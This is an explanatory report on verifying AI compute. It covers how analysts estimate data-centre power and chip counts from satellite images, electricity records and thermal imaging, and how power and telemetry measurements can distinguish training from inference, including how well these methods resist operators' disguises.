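At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 per tower. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which by standard conversions is about 212 megawatts. The towers remove more heat than the computers produce but less than the whole site produces, so the IT power should be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

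The model depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that only doubled the true figure might have been harder to spot.

Suppose the fans at an undeclared site imply 100 megawatts of IT power. According to PurePC, when Epoch AI launched its database in late 2025, it was 80% confident that the true value was between 66% and 150% of its estimate, which for this site means 66–150 megawatts. Epoch AI now says that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which narrows the range to about 71–140 megawatts.

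When Epoch AI compared its model with other evidence, such as known numbers of chips, the predictions were 77% to 118% of the reference values. But it had tuned the model on the same data, so errors at a new site could well be larger. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

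Other evidence can narrow the range of power estimates. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. At Horinger, four buildings had an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The substation could supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230. Backup capacity is a less reliable check at the largest AI sites, because their generators increasingly cover only part of the load.

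### From megawatts to chips

To estimate the number of chips, an analyst divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power. The power per chip depends on the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show. Epoch AI usually infers the type from who owns the site and when it opened. For example, it assumes that a site Microsoft opened in the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200 chips.

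At Horinger, the analysts assumed that the buildings used Huawei's own chips, and they reduced each building's capacity to 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. The three buildings in operation by August 2026 totalled 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, which would give about 1,190 per megawatt.

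With no known owner, an analyst might have to allow for both. For the 100-megawatt estimate, the number of H100-equivalents would be:

| True IT power | Chips like those at Horinger | Chips 2.5 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 66 megawatts | 31,000 | 79,000 |
| 100 megawatts | 48,000 | 119,000 |
| 150 megawatts | 71,000 | 179,000 |

The highest figure is nearly six times the lowest, and uncertainty about the chips and about the power contribute about equally to that spread. At 40% utilisation, even 31,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine days, so the site is a concern at that threshold on any estimate in the table. The spread matters much more when estimating how long the site would take to match the estimated training compute of Grok 4, which could be anywhere from 80 to 460 days.

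### How much of the world Epoch AI has mapped

When the database launched, the sites Epoch AI had identified held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, as PurePC reports. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, instead reports that 15% was the hidden share. PurePC is right, since 15% matches the 2.5 million H100-equivalents at those sites.

Coverage has since grown a great deal, so the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten used in their chip accounts is out of date. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44%, across 86 sites. The organisation's methodology page put it at 46% by 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

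On the latest figures, between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing power is still missing from Epoch AI's map, so a site's absence from it is not evidence that the site is being hidden. The map mostly covers large American sites that opened in 2024 or later, and Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with public claims about two large sites. One was a 100-megawatt data centre that the developer Khazna was building at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The study used free Sentinel-2 and Google Earth images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

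Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this, showing a perimeter and a dark strip that a sharper image later revealed to be the start of a road. On 21 April 2025 the company said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and builders were still working on them in late May. The metal frame was only nearing completion on 22 August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

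Khazna also promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the later date was always more plausible.

For xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, the study relied mainly on a high-resolution Airbus image from 19 October 2025, which shows three substations. The local utility had given the capacity of two of them as 8 and 150 megawatts. The third was about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the study inferred a similar capacity. The utility's plans for another 150 megawatts at the site supported this. The inference was good, but it relied on the utility's figures. Epoch AI's cooling estimates for Colossus were much less precise, at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300.

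The most useful discovery at Colossus was that xAI had more gas turbines than its permits allowed. It had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a specially commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. The study calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The October satellite image shows 12. Outsiders can therefore detect when an operator has more equipment than it has declared, at least where they are free to fly over the site.

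Neither case involved finding an unknown site. The earliest Ajman image, taken five months before the announcement, shows only two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, which could have become almost anything. The study concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than for finding unknown data centres, and that even very large data centres may look too generic to identify.

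The best time to look for an undeclared data centre is during construction, because the outside changes very little once the building is finished. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builders have planned.

### Clymer's classifier

Software might make a wider search affordable. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a data-centre classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

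The classifier's perfect detection rate above 10 megawatts may overstate its accuracy. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites of that size were in the sample. If there were only ten, a classifier that detects 75% of such sites would still have about a 6% chance of finding them all. Finding all of a hundred sites would be much stronger evidence.

They also don't give a false-alarm rate, which matters just as much in a search. If a classifier examined 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of those that weren't data centres, analysts would have about 1,000 false leads to check. That might be manageable for an intelligence agency but not for a small research group.

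The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection as still mostly conceptual, partly because data centres are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings. Clymer's result suggests that this view is too pessimistic for large sites. But recognising a data centre in a preselected image is easier than finding one in a whole country.

### Why 10 megawatts matters

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well the search works at four sizes. The table's last column uses the earlier capacity formula at 40% utilisation.

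| H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody hides the site | If the operator hides it | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable | May escape detection | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Much harder to detect | Harder still | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | No distinctive outside feature | No distinctive outside feature | 8 years |

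The decline comes from the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to shed about 10 megawatts of heat, using rows of tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Such equipment makes economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A large cooling array beside a small building is therefore unusual.

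That 3% is still about 30,000 buildings in every million. The data centre stands out because its array is much larger than the rooftop units ordinary buildings usually have. An operator could make it look less unusual by using a larger building than necessary, but would have to pay for the extra space.

At the scale of 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled chillers replace cooling towers. Designs for 1-megawatt data centres use these chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use the same equipment. About 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers, and because these tend to be large buildings, they account for 19% of commercial floor space. An analyst who flagged every building with a chiller would mostly flag buildings that are not data centres.

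A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Its cooling units look like ordinary commercial air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. The site has no distinctive visible features, so sharper images would not help.

Koopmanschap and Barten are cautious about the 10-megawatt limit, which rests on Clymer's analysis alone. A more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be finding them. The two researchers' estimates for hidden sites are even less certain, because they think deliberate concealment has not been studied enough.

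Even if the limit stays at 10 megawatts, the computing power that fits under it will grow. If chips become 1.6 times more efficient each year, the figure Scher and Thiergart use, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 41,000 H100-equivalents after three years, rather than 10,000. It would then reach 10^25 FLOP in a week instead of a month.

### Aircraft and thermal cameras

Drones and other aircraft can photograph a site from the side and in centimetre detail. This helps to identify cooling equipment that is ambiguous from above, but a small data centre with ordinary air conditioning still looks like an ordinary building. Unlike satellites, aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, or have to fly without it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that states, the most likely owners of large hidden sites, can deny that permission.

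Thermal cameras detect heat, which no data centre can avoid producing. A 10-megawatt data centre in a building of 2,000 square metres gives off about 5 kilowatts per square metre of floor, around five times as much as full sunlight delivers. The Federation of American Scientists expects walls, roofs, chillers and substations to produce useful heat signatures. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, takes images with pixels as small as 3.5 metres across on the ground. The building would cover about 160 of these pixels, while a shipping container would cover two or three.

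Thermal cameras can miss a data centre because they mainly measure surface temperature, while a data centre sheds most of its heat into moving air or water vapour. The roof of a well-insulated hall may be no warmer than the roofs around it. Factories and bakeries also give off heat, so a warm building is not necessarily a data centre. The Federation leaves thermal satellite imagery to future research and reports no detection rate for it.

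For now, thermal cameras seem more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out whether a known site is operating and what cooling it has. Heat at night from a supposedly empty warehouse would be a good reason to investigate.

An underground site would be hidden from most cameras, but it would still need an outlet for its heat. Sensors in the ground nearby might also detect vibrations from pumps and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten regard such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since someone first has to know where to put them, and vibration damping could hide the signal. Building underground would presumably cost far more than building above ground.

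### Electricity records

A utility company can look for undeclared data centres among customers that use a lot of power at a steady rate, day and night. This pattern rules out most offices and shops, which use much less power when they are empty. However, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, as do many hospitals and universities.

Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centres especially closely, because they too are buildings full of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. Electricity records alone would not be enough to tell a mine from an AI data centre of the same size.

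At 1 megawatt, similar customers also include cold-storage warehouses, large hotels and telephone exchanges. At 100 kilowatts, there are millions of them in the United States alone. The verifier also needs the utility to cooperate, which is realistic for a domestic regulator but much less so for a foreign government investigating a rival.

Electricity records are most useful in combination with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but uses 10 megawatts around the clock is worth a visit, even though neither fact would be suspicious alone. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two sources as independent, which is reasonable when nobody is hiding anything. A concealing operator would try to defeat both, making the combination less reliable than the sources' separate error rates suggest.

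### Sites that generate their own power

An operator can stay out of the utility's records by generating its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten call this relatively straightforward at any scale, but someone may notice the generating equipment. The gas turbines at Colossus were visible from the air, and such turbines also require an air-quality permit in the United States. The Ulanqab campus relies on 420 megawatts of wind farms and on batteries, according to Lebanon24. If each wind turbine had a capacity of 6 megawatts, there would be 70 of them, which would be easy to see.

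A data centre's generators may not be next to its computers. For its Colossus 2 site near Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI, quoted by Jacobs, suggests that it may have done so to get faster approval. There is no suggestion that xAI was hiding the site, but anyone who searched only Tennessee's permits would have missed the turbines. Analysts should therefore also follow power lines and gas pipes beyond the site.

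Off-grid power conceals small sites better than large ones. A 10-megawatt site needs only a few generators, similar to those that factories and hospitals own. Off-grid power also attracts less suspicion as it becomes more common, and Koopmanschap and Barten think policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make it more common.

Intercepting internet traffic is not a reliable way to find undeclared data centres, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the site. Outside connections carry only occasional downloads and uploads. An operator can disconnect the training network from the internet, although a run spread across several sites would still need links between them.

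### What the outside of a building cannot show

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about a site's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support the Federation's position on power capacity, but Heim and Pilz are still right about the chips. Even at Horinger, which Huawei had announced, the type of chip was inferred from the owner and the date.

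Images can sometimes distinguish AI computing from ordinary computing. Epoch AI does not count the northern part of the Horinger campus as AI capacity because it lacks the heavy cooling of the other two zones. Among buildings that do have heavy cooling, nothing on the outside distinguishes a military user from a bank, or training from inference. Fast power readings may help tell training from inference, but they generally require access to the site's electrical supply.

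Images cannot show who a data centre's tenants are, and Epoch AI notes that rental arrangements for a particular site are often secret. A verifier who finds an undeclared building full of accelerators has good reason to demand an explanation from its owner, but the owner may be a landlord who does not know what the tenants are computing.

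## Telling training from inference by power and chip readings

A verifier with access to a data centre's chips or power supply can check whether chips that are supposedly serving a model are training one, because the two jobs draw power differently. In synchronous training, the usual method for large models, each chip processes its own share of the work and then waits while all the chips exchange their adjustments. Arithmetic uses more power than waiting, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published figures in which arithmetic fills 55–80% of each cycle and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. At that rate, the power draw of a 100-megawatt training job would swing by about 30 megawatts roughly once a second.

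Inference has no steady cycle of this kind. Serving software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing, and separate copies of the model are not synchronized. Power draw may fluctuate as much as it does in training, but irregularly.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), which describes a cluster of about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, warns that these power swings can threaten grid stability and damage the site's own power equipment.

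Training and inference both begin with a forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training then adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Finally, an optimiser update makes the changes. This update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power, and a sensor close to the chip can detect the drop.

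### Whom the verifier has to trust

| Measurement | What the verifier must trust | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | The chip and the software that reports its readings | A data feed from each chip |
| Current probe on a chip's power cable | Its own probe | Physical access to the servers |
| Timing and memory tests | Neither the chip nor the computer that controls it | Some of the chip's time or memory |
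| Power meter for a whole site | Its own meter | A sealed meter on the power supply |

Telemetry gives the most varied information and is the easiest to collect, but it is also the easiest for a dishonest operator to falsify. Readings from a site meter are much harder to falsify, but the meter produces only one number at a time for thousands of chips.

### Readings from the chip

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded nine readings once a second: power, temperature, memory in use, two measures of how busy the chip was, two clock speeds, and data traffic in and out. None of these reveals the customer's code, data or model weights. The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Training accounted for 867 runs and inference for 352. The rest included scientific simulation, video processing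 and cryptocurrency mining.

Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each window, and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. It correctly labelled 98.2% of the windows as training or not training. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training.

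For those figures, the classifier had been trained on similar runs, including disguised ones. A new disguise is a harder test. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier after each round. They then tested it on each family with that family left out of its training. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises developed without inside knowledge of the classifier.

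The disguises hardest to detect were designed with a copy of the previous classifier, which they evaded up to 94% of the time. The new classifier detected 87% of one family of these disguises and 43% of the other before it had trained on examples of them, and all of them afterward. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret and retrain it often.

All the runs used a single machine with at most eight chips. Disguised training across several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or more, because the data traffic between chips left extra traces. This is encouraging for large clusters, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test any.

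The results also depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud company monitoring a customer can usually rely on them because it controls the computer that collects them, but a regulator monitoring the cloud company cannot. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that an operator could invent readings or replay a recording of permitted work, and that improving the classifier would not help.

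Rahman and Tajdari say that to prevent this, chips would need readings that software cannot alter, signatures that prove where the readings came from, and a way to confirm that the operator has not replaced the monitoring program. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no built-in tamper-proof log.

Measuring a computer's total power use can reveal disguises that chip telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 of their workloads on a desktop computer connected to a smart plug. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than the AI chip's reading. With four kinds of disguise, the difference was 180–230 watts, because they kept the computer's main processor busy.

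### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe instead of telemetry. They clamped it around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, 930 of genuine work and 680 of disguised training. The genuine work was training and inference with 17 open models, plus 25 non-AI workloads.

A random forest sorted the genuine recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with about 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. Accuracy was still about 95% after Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so a cheaper probe might be enough.

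The 97% figure excludes the disguised recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp tested each of four disguises with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifiers detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. They detected the fourth, which mixed small updates with a lot of inference, between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp chose the rule's threshold to avoid any false alarms in their existing recordings, so the rule may do worse on new ones.

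The disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. At the upper end, a training run that normally takes a month would take more than three. The experiment used only one chip, and its inference recordings covered reading prompts but not writing answers, which takes up much of the time in ordinary serving.

At a large site, it would be enough to fit probes to a random sample of chips. If a fifth of the chips are training, a random sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8^20). This works only if the operator cannot move the job away from the sampled chips. Hiding from the operator which chips are sampled would be hard, since someone has to open the servers to fit the probes.

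### Testing whether a chip is busy

Monfared and colleagues designed tests for a verifier who trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the chip a problem and times the answer, which arrives late if another job is using the chip. Three of the tests use calculations that keep different parts of the chip busy. These tests also consume power and slow down legitimate work.

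The fourth test checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills much of it with random data, then at unpredictable times sends a query that the chip can answer quickly only if the data is still there. In a trial with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, keeping the data in the computer's ordinary memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds.

An 80-gigabyte chip would have 20 gigabytes left for other work. At the memory needs given earlier, that is enough to serve a model of about 10 billion parameters but to train one of only about 1.2 billion. The memory test uses little power, but it also leaves an honest operator with much less memory.

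These tests show that a chip is busy, but not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues tried them on chips running language models but did not calculate error rates. The tests seem best suited to chips that the operator says are idle.

### Following the training rhythm at the site meter

Kimpson and colleagues propose that the verifier own and seal a single power meter for the whole site. The meter is far too slow to detect an optimiser update, but it can register the once-a-second cycle.

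The rhythm of a real training run varies because each step can't finish until the slowest chip does. An overheating chip or a congested connection can change the pace for seconds or hours. In simulations, a test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, 59% when the rhythm varied by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23% when it varied by 0.4.

To follow a moving rhythm, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy:

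1. Measure the site's power 20 times a second for five minutes and subtract the average.
2. Cut the recording into 16-second frames, starting a new one every 8 seconds. This gives 36 overlapping frames.
3. For each frame, calculate how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The result is a spectrogram, a grid of frequencies over time.
4. Compare each value with the median for its frame: contrast = ln(strength ÷ median strength). A contrast of 0 is typical, and a contrast of 3 means about 20 times the median.
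5. Choose one frequency in each frame to form a path through the grid. The path's score is

   V = (sum of contrasts − λ × number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames.

One frequency step is 0.0625 cycles per second, and the penalty λ is 1.
6. Find the path with the highest score, and flag the recording if that score is above a threshold.

The penalty separates a drifting rhythm from random peaks. Suppose a training signal has a contrast of 3 in each of three successive frames and moves by one frequency step in total. The path that follows it scores (9 − 1) ÷ 3 = 2.67. Inference might produce three peaks with a contrast of 2 each, with 11 steps between the first and second and 6 between the second and third. A path through all three would score (6 − 17) ÷ 3 = −3.67. A path that stayed at the first peak's frequency, with a contrast of 0 in the other two frames, would score (2 − 0)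 ÷ 3 = 0.67.

With 23 frequencies and 36 frames, there are 23^36 possible paths, too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm goes through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each frequency, so it finds the best path overall with about 18,500 comparisons.

Kimpson and colleagues scored simulated recordings of sites that mainly ran inference and set the threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of the recordings exceeded. At this 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected every undisguised training run whose rhythm wandered by up to 0.4 cycles per second. It detected 96% of such runs when the wander was 1.5 cycles per second, the largest they tried.

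The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% when each reading was averaged over a full second, which smooths away a one-second cycle, and to 33% when the meter took only one reading a second. If the meter filters out fast changes before it takes a reading, it needs about 3.4 readings a second.

Existing equipment may not measure power often enough to tell training from inference. The power supplies in the 100-megawatt cluster averaged their readings over one second, and the monitoring system recorded them only every few seconds. Rahman and Tajdari could work with one reading a second because they also had memory use, temperature and other signals.

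All the site-meter results come from simulated power readings. The training simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference simulation themselves and have not checked it against a real site. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a similar, nearly regular cycle in real chip-level measurements, but its figures for a whole data centre are also synthetic.

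The simulated sites were also simpler than many real ones. The main job, either training or inference, accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. In a separate test, more elaborate classifiers still detected a training run that made up half the load. Kimpson and colleagues also reduced the main run to a fifth of the load, but filled the rest with smaller training jobs rather than inference.

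Their results therefore do not cover a site that trains on a fifth of its chips and serves customers with the rest. Separate meters for each hall or row of racks might help, because training could make up a larger share of the load on some meters than across the whole site.

### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. The path-tracking method detected at least 95% of the recordings at 43 of them.

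The strongest disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings. When the verifier combined a full day of recordings, it missed 13% of runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The disguise did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of work, so the operator needed 93% more compute to get the same result. Tuning the training settings reduced the extra compute to 81%.

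At a 93% penalty, a 10,000-chip cluster would need 56 days instead of 29 to match an ordinary run of 10^25 FLOP. The extra time might be unacceptable to a company racing its competitors but acceptable to a state with spare chips.

The penalty estimate comes from a model with 30 million parameters, 2,400 times smaller than Covenant-72B. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could differ for the largest models and that someone could find a better disguise.

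### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if hidden training is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 jobs are hidden training and that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would flag about 10 hidden training jobs (98.9% of 10) and 30 other jobs (3.06% of 990), so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

The general formula is

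share of flags that are correct = d × h ÷ (d × h + f × (1 − h)),

where h is the share of jobs that are hidden training, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Hidden training jobs per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |

If the 10 hidden jobs used the hardest disguise, which the classifier detects 43% of the time, only about 12% of the flags would be correct.

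A better detection rate would hardly change the result for undisguised jobs, because detecting all 10 would still leave about 30 false flags. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.3% would make 77% of the flags correct. The verifier can lower the false-alarm rate by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a job, but it will then miss more hidden training.

### When repeated observation helps

Rahman and Tajdari's error rates are for 30-second windows, and a one-hour job contains 120 of them. If one suspicious window were enough to flag a job, and errors were independent, the verifier would flag about 98% of innocent one-hour jobs. The site meter has the same problem. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day at every innocent site.

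A verifier can remove most false flags by requiring repeated evidence. Suppose it retests the 40 flagged jobs and the errors in the second test are independent of those in the first. The second test would flag nearly all 10 hidden jobs but only about one of the 30 innocent jobs, so about 91% of the remaining flags would be correct.

Kimpson and colleagues keep a running total across recordings. They compare each recording's score with those of 5,000 simulated innocent recordings, find p, which is roughly the fraction of simulated scores that are at least as high, and multiply the total by 1 ÷ (2√p). A typical innocent score multiplies the total by about 0.7, while a score higher than all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000, so two such high scores in a row are enough.

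If the errors are independent, this rule keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. The guarantee applies only if the verifier never resets the total. If the verifier reset it daily, with a 0.1% risk each day, about 30% of innocent sites would have at least one false alarm within a year.

The rule flagged 44% of training runs using the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching longer would hardly help catch the rest, because for nearly all of them the evidence did not build up over time.

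Repeated tests also fail to clear a non-training job that always resembles training. If 15 of the 30 false flags came from such jobs, a second test would flag all 15 again, and only about 39% of the remaining flags would be correct. If all 30 came from such jobs, the second test would be almost useless. Rahman and Tajdari do not report whether their false flags were spread across many jobs or concentrated in a few.

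A second kind of measurement can help if its errors have different causes from those of the first. For example, memory readings might show that a job is not training even though its power use resembles training.

### Innocent work that resembles training

Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads that did not train a model, and their classifiers flagged each one at least 97% of the time. One was a non-AI calculation that repeated in a regular loop, another was inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, and a third was a power controller that cycled up and down. The other two did most or all of the calculations of training but did not update a model.

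Ordinary commercial work may cause the same problem. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that evaluating a model on a large batch of questions, or running a group of servers that only process prompts, could produce a regular cycle. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap at chip level. They ran 286 inference and other non-training configurations on an H100, and 35% had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. Their classifier therefore also relies on how the readings change over time.

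A chip's power controller is less likely to cause false alarms at a large site. Kimpson and colleagues observed that power management caused a slow oscillation on a single A100. Controllers on different chips are not synchronized, so their combined swing should grow only with the square root of the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, it would be about 100 times that of one chip, while synchronous training would multiply the swing by 10,000.

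The verifier could list the rhythms at each site that have innocent causes, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for noise from their instruments. Making the list would require access to the site. An operator who knew the list could disguise hidden training by matching it to one of the listed rhythms. The verifier would also need recordings of innocent work to set the detection threshold. If the operator was secretly training during those recordings, the threshold would be too high.

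Some sites will be allowed to fine-tune models or do small training runs, so a training rhythm there is not evidence of wrongdoing. The verifier would have to find out which job caused the rhythm and how large that job was. The site's total energy use sets only a loose limit on the job's size.

### Power smoothing

Operators have good reasons to smooth out the power swings of the training cycle. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) warn that chips can drop from peak power to idle within milliseconds and that the resulting disturbances can damage transformers and generators. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes possible grid-connection rules that would limit how much a data centre's power may oscillate.

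Engineers at the 100-megawatt cluster used software that gives the chips extra calculations when their power use would otherwise drop. This smoothing eliminated the visible training pulses across the cluster and slowed training by less than 3%. The strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested added far more overhead.

This result is hard to reconcile with the simulations, in which filling the pauses never prevented detection. The engineers wanted to protect the grid and did not test a detector, so a faint rhythm may have remained. In the simulations, the smaller training jobs kept their own rhythms, and the path-tracking method may have detected those instead. Until someone tests the method at a real site with smoothing, its detection rates are reliable at most for sites without smoothing.

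Hardware can also smooth the power draw. EasyRider puts energy storage and electrical filters in each rack and requires no changes to the training software. Jensen and colleagues tested a 10-kilowatt prototype, about a tenth of the power of a modern AI rack. Large batteries are another option, although *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes controlling them well enough as an open problem. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying some training jobs by a few seconds so that their power cycles partly cancel out.

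A smooth power supply is not suspicious, but it is weak evidence that no training is taking place. If the site uses batteries, the verifier can put its meter between the batteries and the chips, or measure the batteries directly, since they have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the energy storage is inside the racks, the verifier would need to put meters there.

Software smoothing is harder to counter because it runs extra calculations that keep the chips' own power draw steady. A fast probe might distinguish these calculations from training, but Gargiulo and Kulp did not test this.

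### Training without a shared rhythm

Training across several sites does not necessarily remove the rhythm in power use. With DiLoCo, the sites exchange updates only occasionally, but the chips within each site normally still work in step. The rhythm would be weaker at a site whose chips worked in many independent groups, because the groups' power swings would partly cancel out.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated one asynchronous run with an irregular, drifting rhythm. Three classifiers detected it in 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings. The path-tracking method is not designed for training that has no synchronised steps.

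Reinforcement learning may be a bigger gap, because a classifier could correctly label the chips that generate attempts as running inference but miss the smaller cluster that does the training. None of the three detection experiments included reinforcement learning.

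## Checking an operator's account inside the data centre

A cooperative operator can give the verifier a list of every job its chips have run. The verifier then has to check whether the descriptions are true and the list is complete. If an operator describes secret training as customer service, the verifier can catch this by running the job again. The verifier can't rerun a job that was left off the list, so it has to work out how much chip time, electricity and data traffic the listed jobs explain, and check whether the data centre used more.

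### Running the declared work again

The operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could rewrite the false ones afterwards. It commits by sending the verifier a hash of each record, a short string calculated from the record's data, and keeps the records themselves. Changing one character of a record produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.

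Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching records. A protected computer confirms that each record gives the right hash, then repeats the recorded job with the same model, inputs and settings. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an operator that cannot produce a matching record fails the check outright. If the record matches but the repeated job gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned.

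Suppose the records cover equal segments of chip time and a share f of them are false. The chance that k random checks include at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks will include at least one false segment about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). The table applies this formula to a site with 100,000 H100s.

| False segments | Checks for a 95% chance | Chips doing the false work | Time for those chips to reach 10^25 FLOP |
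|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,000 | 58 days |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 | 290 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 | 8 years |

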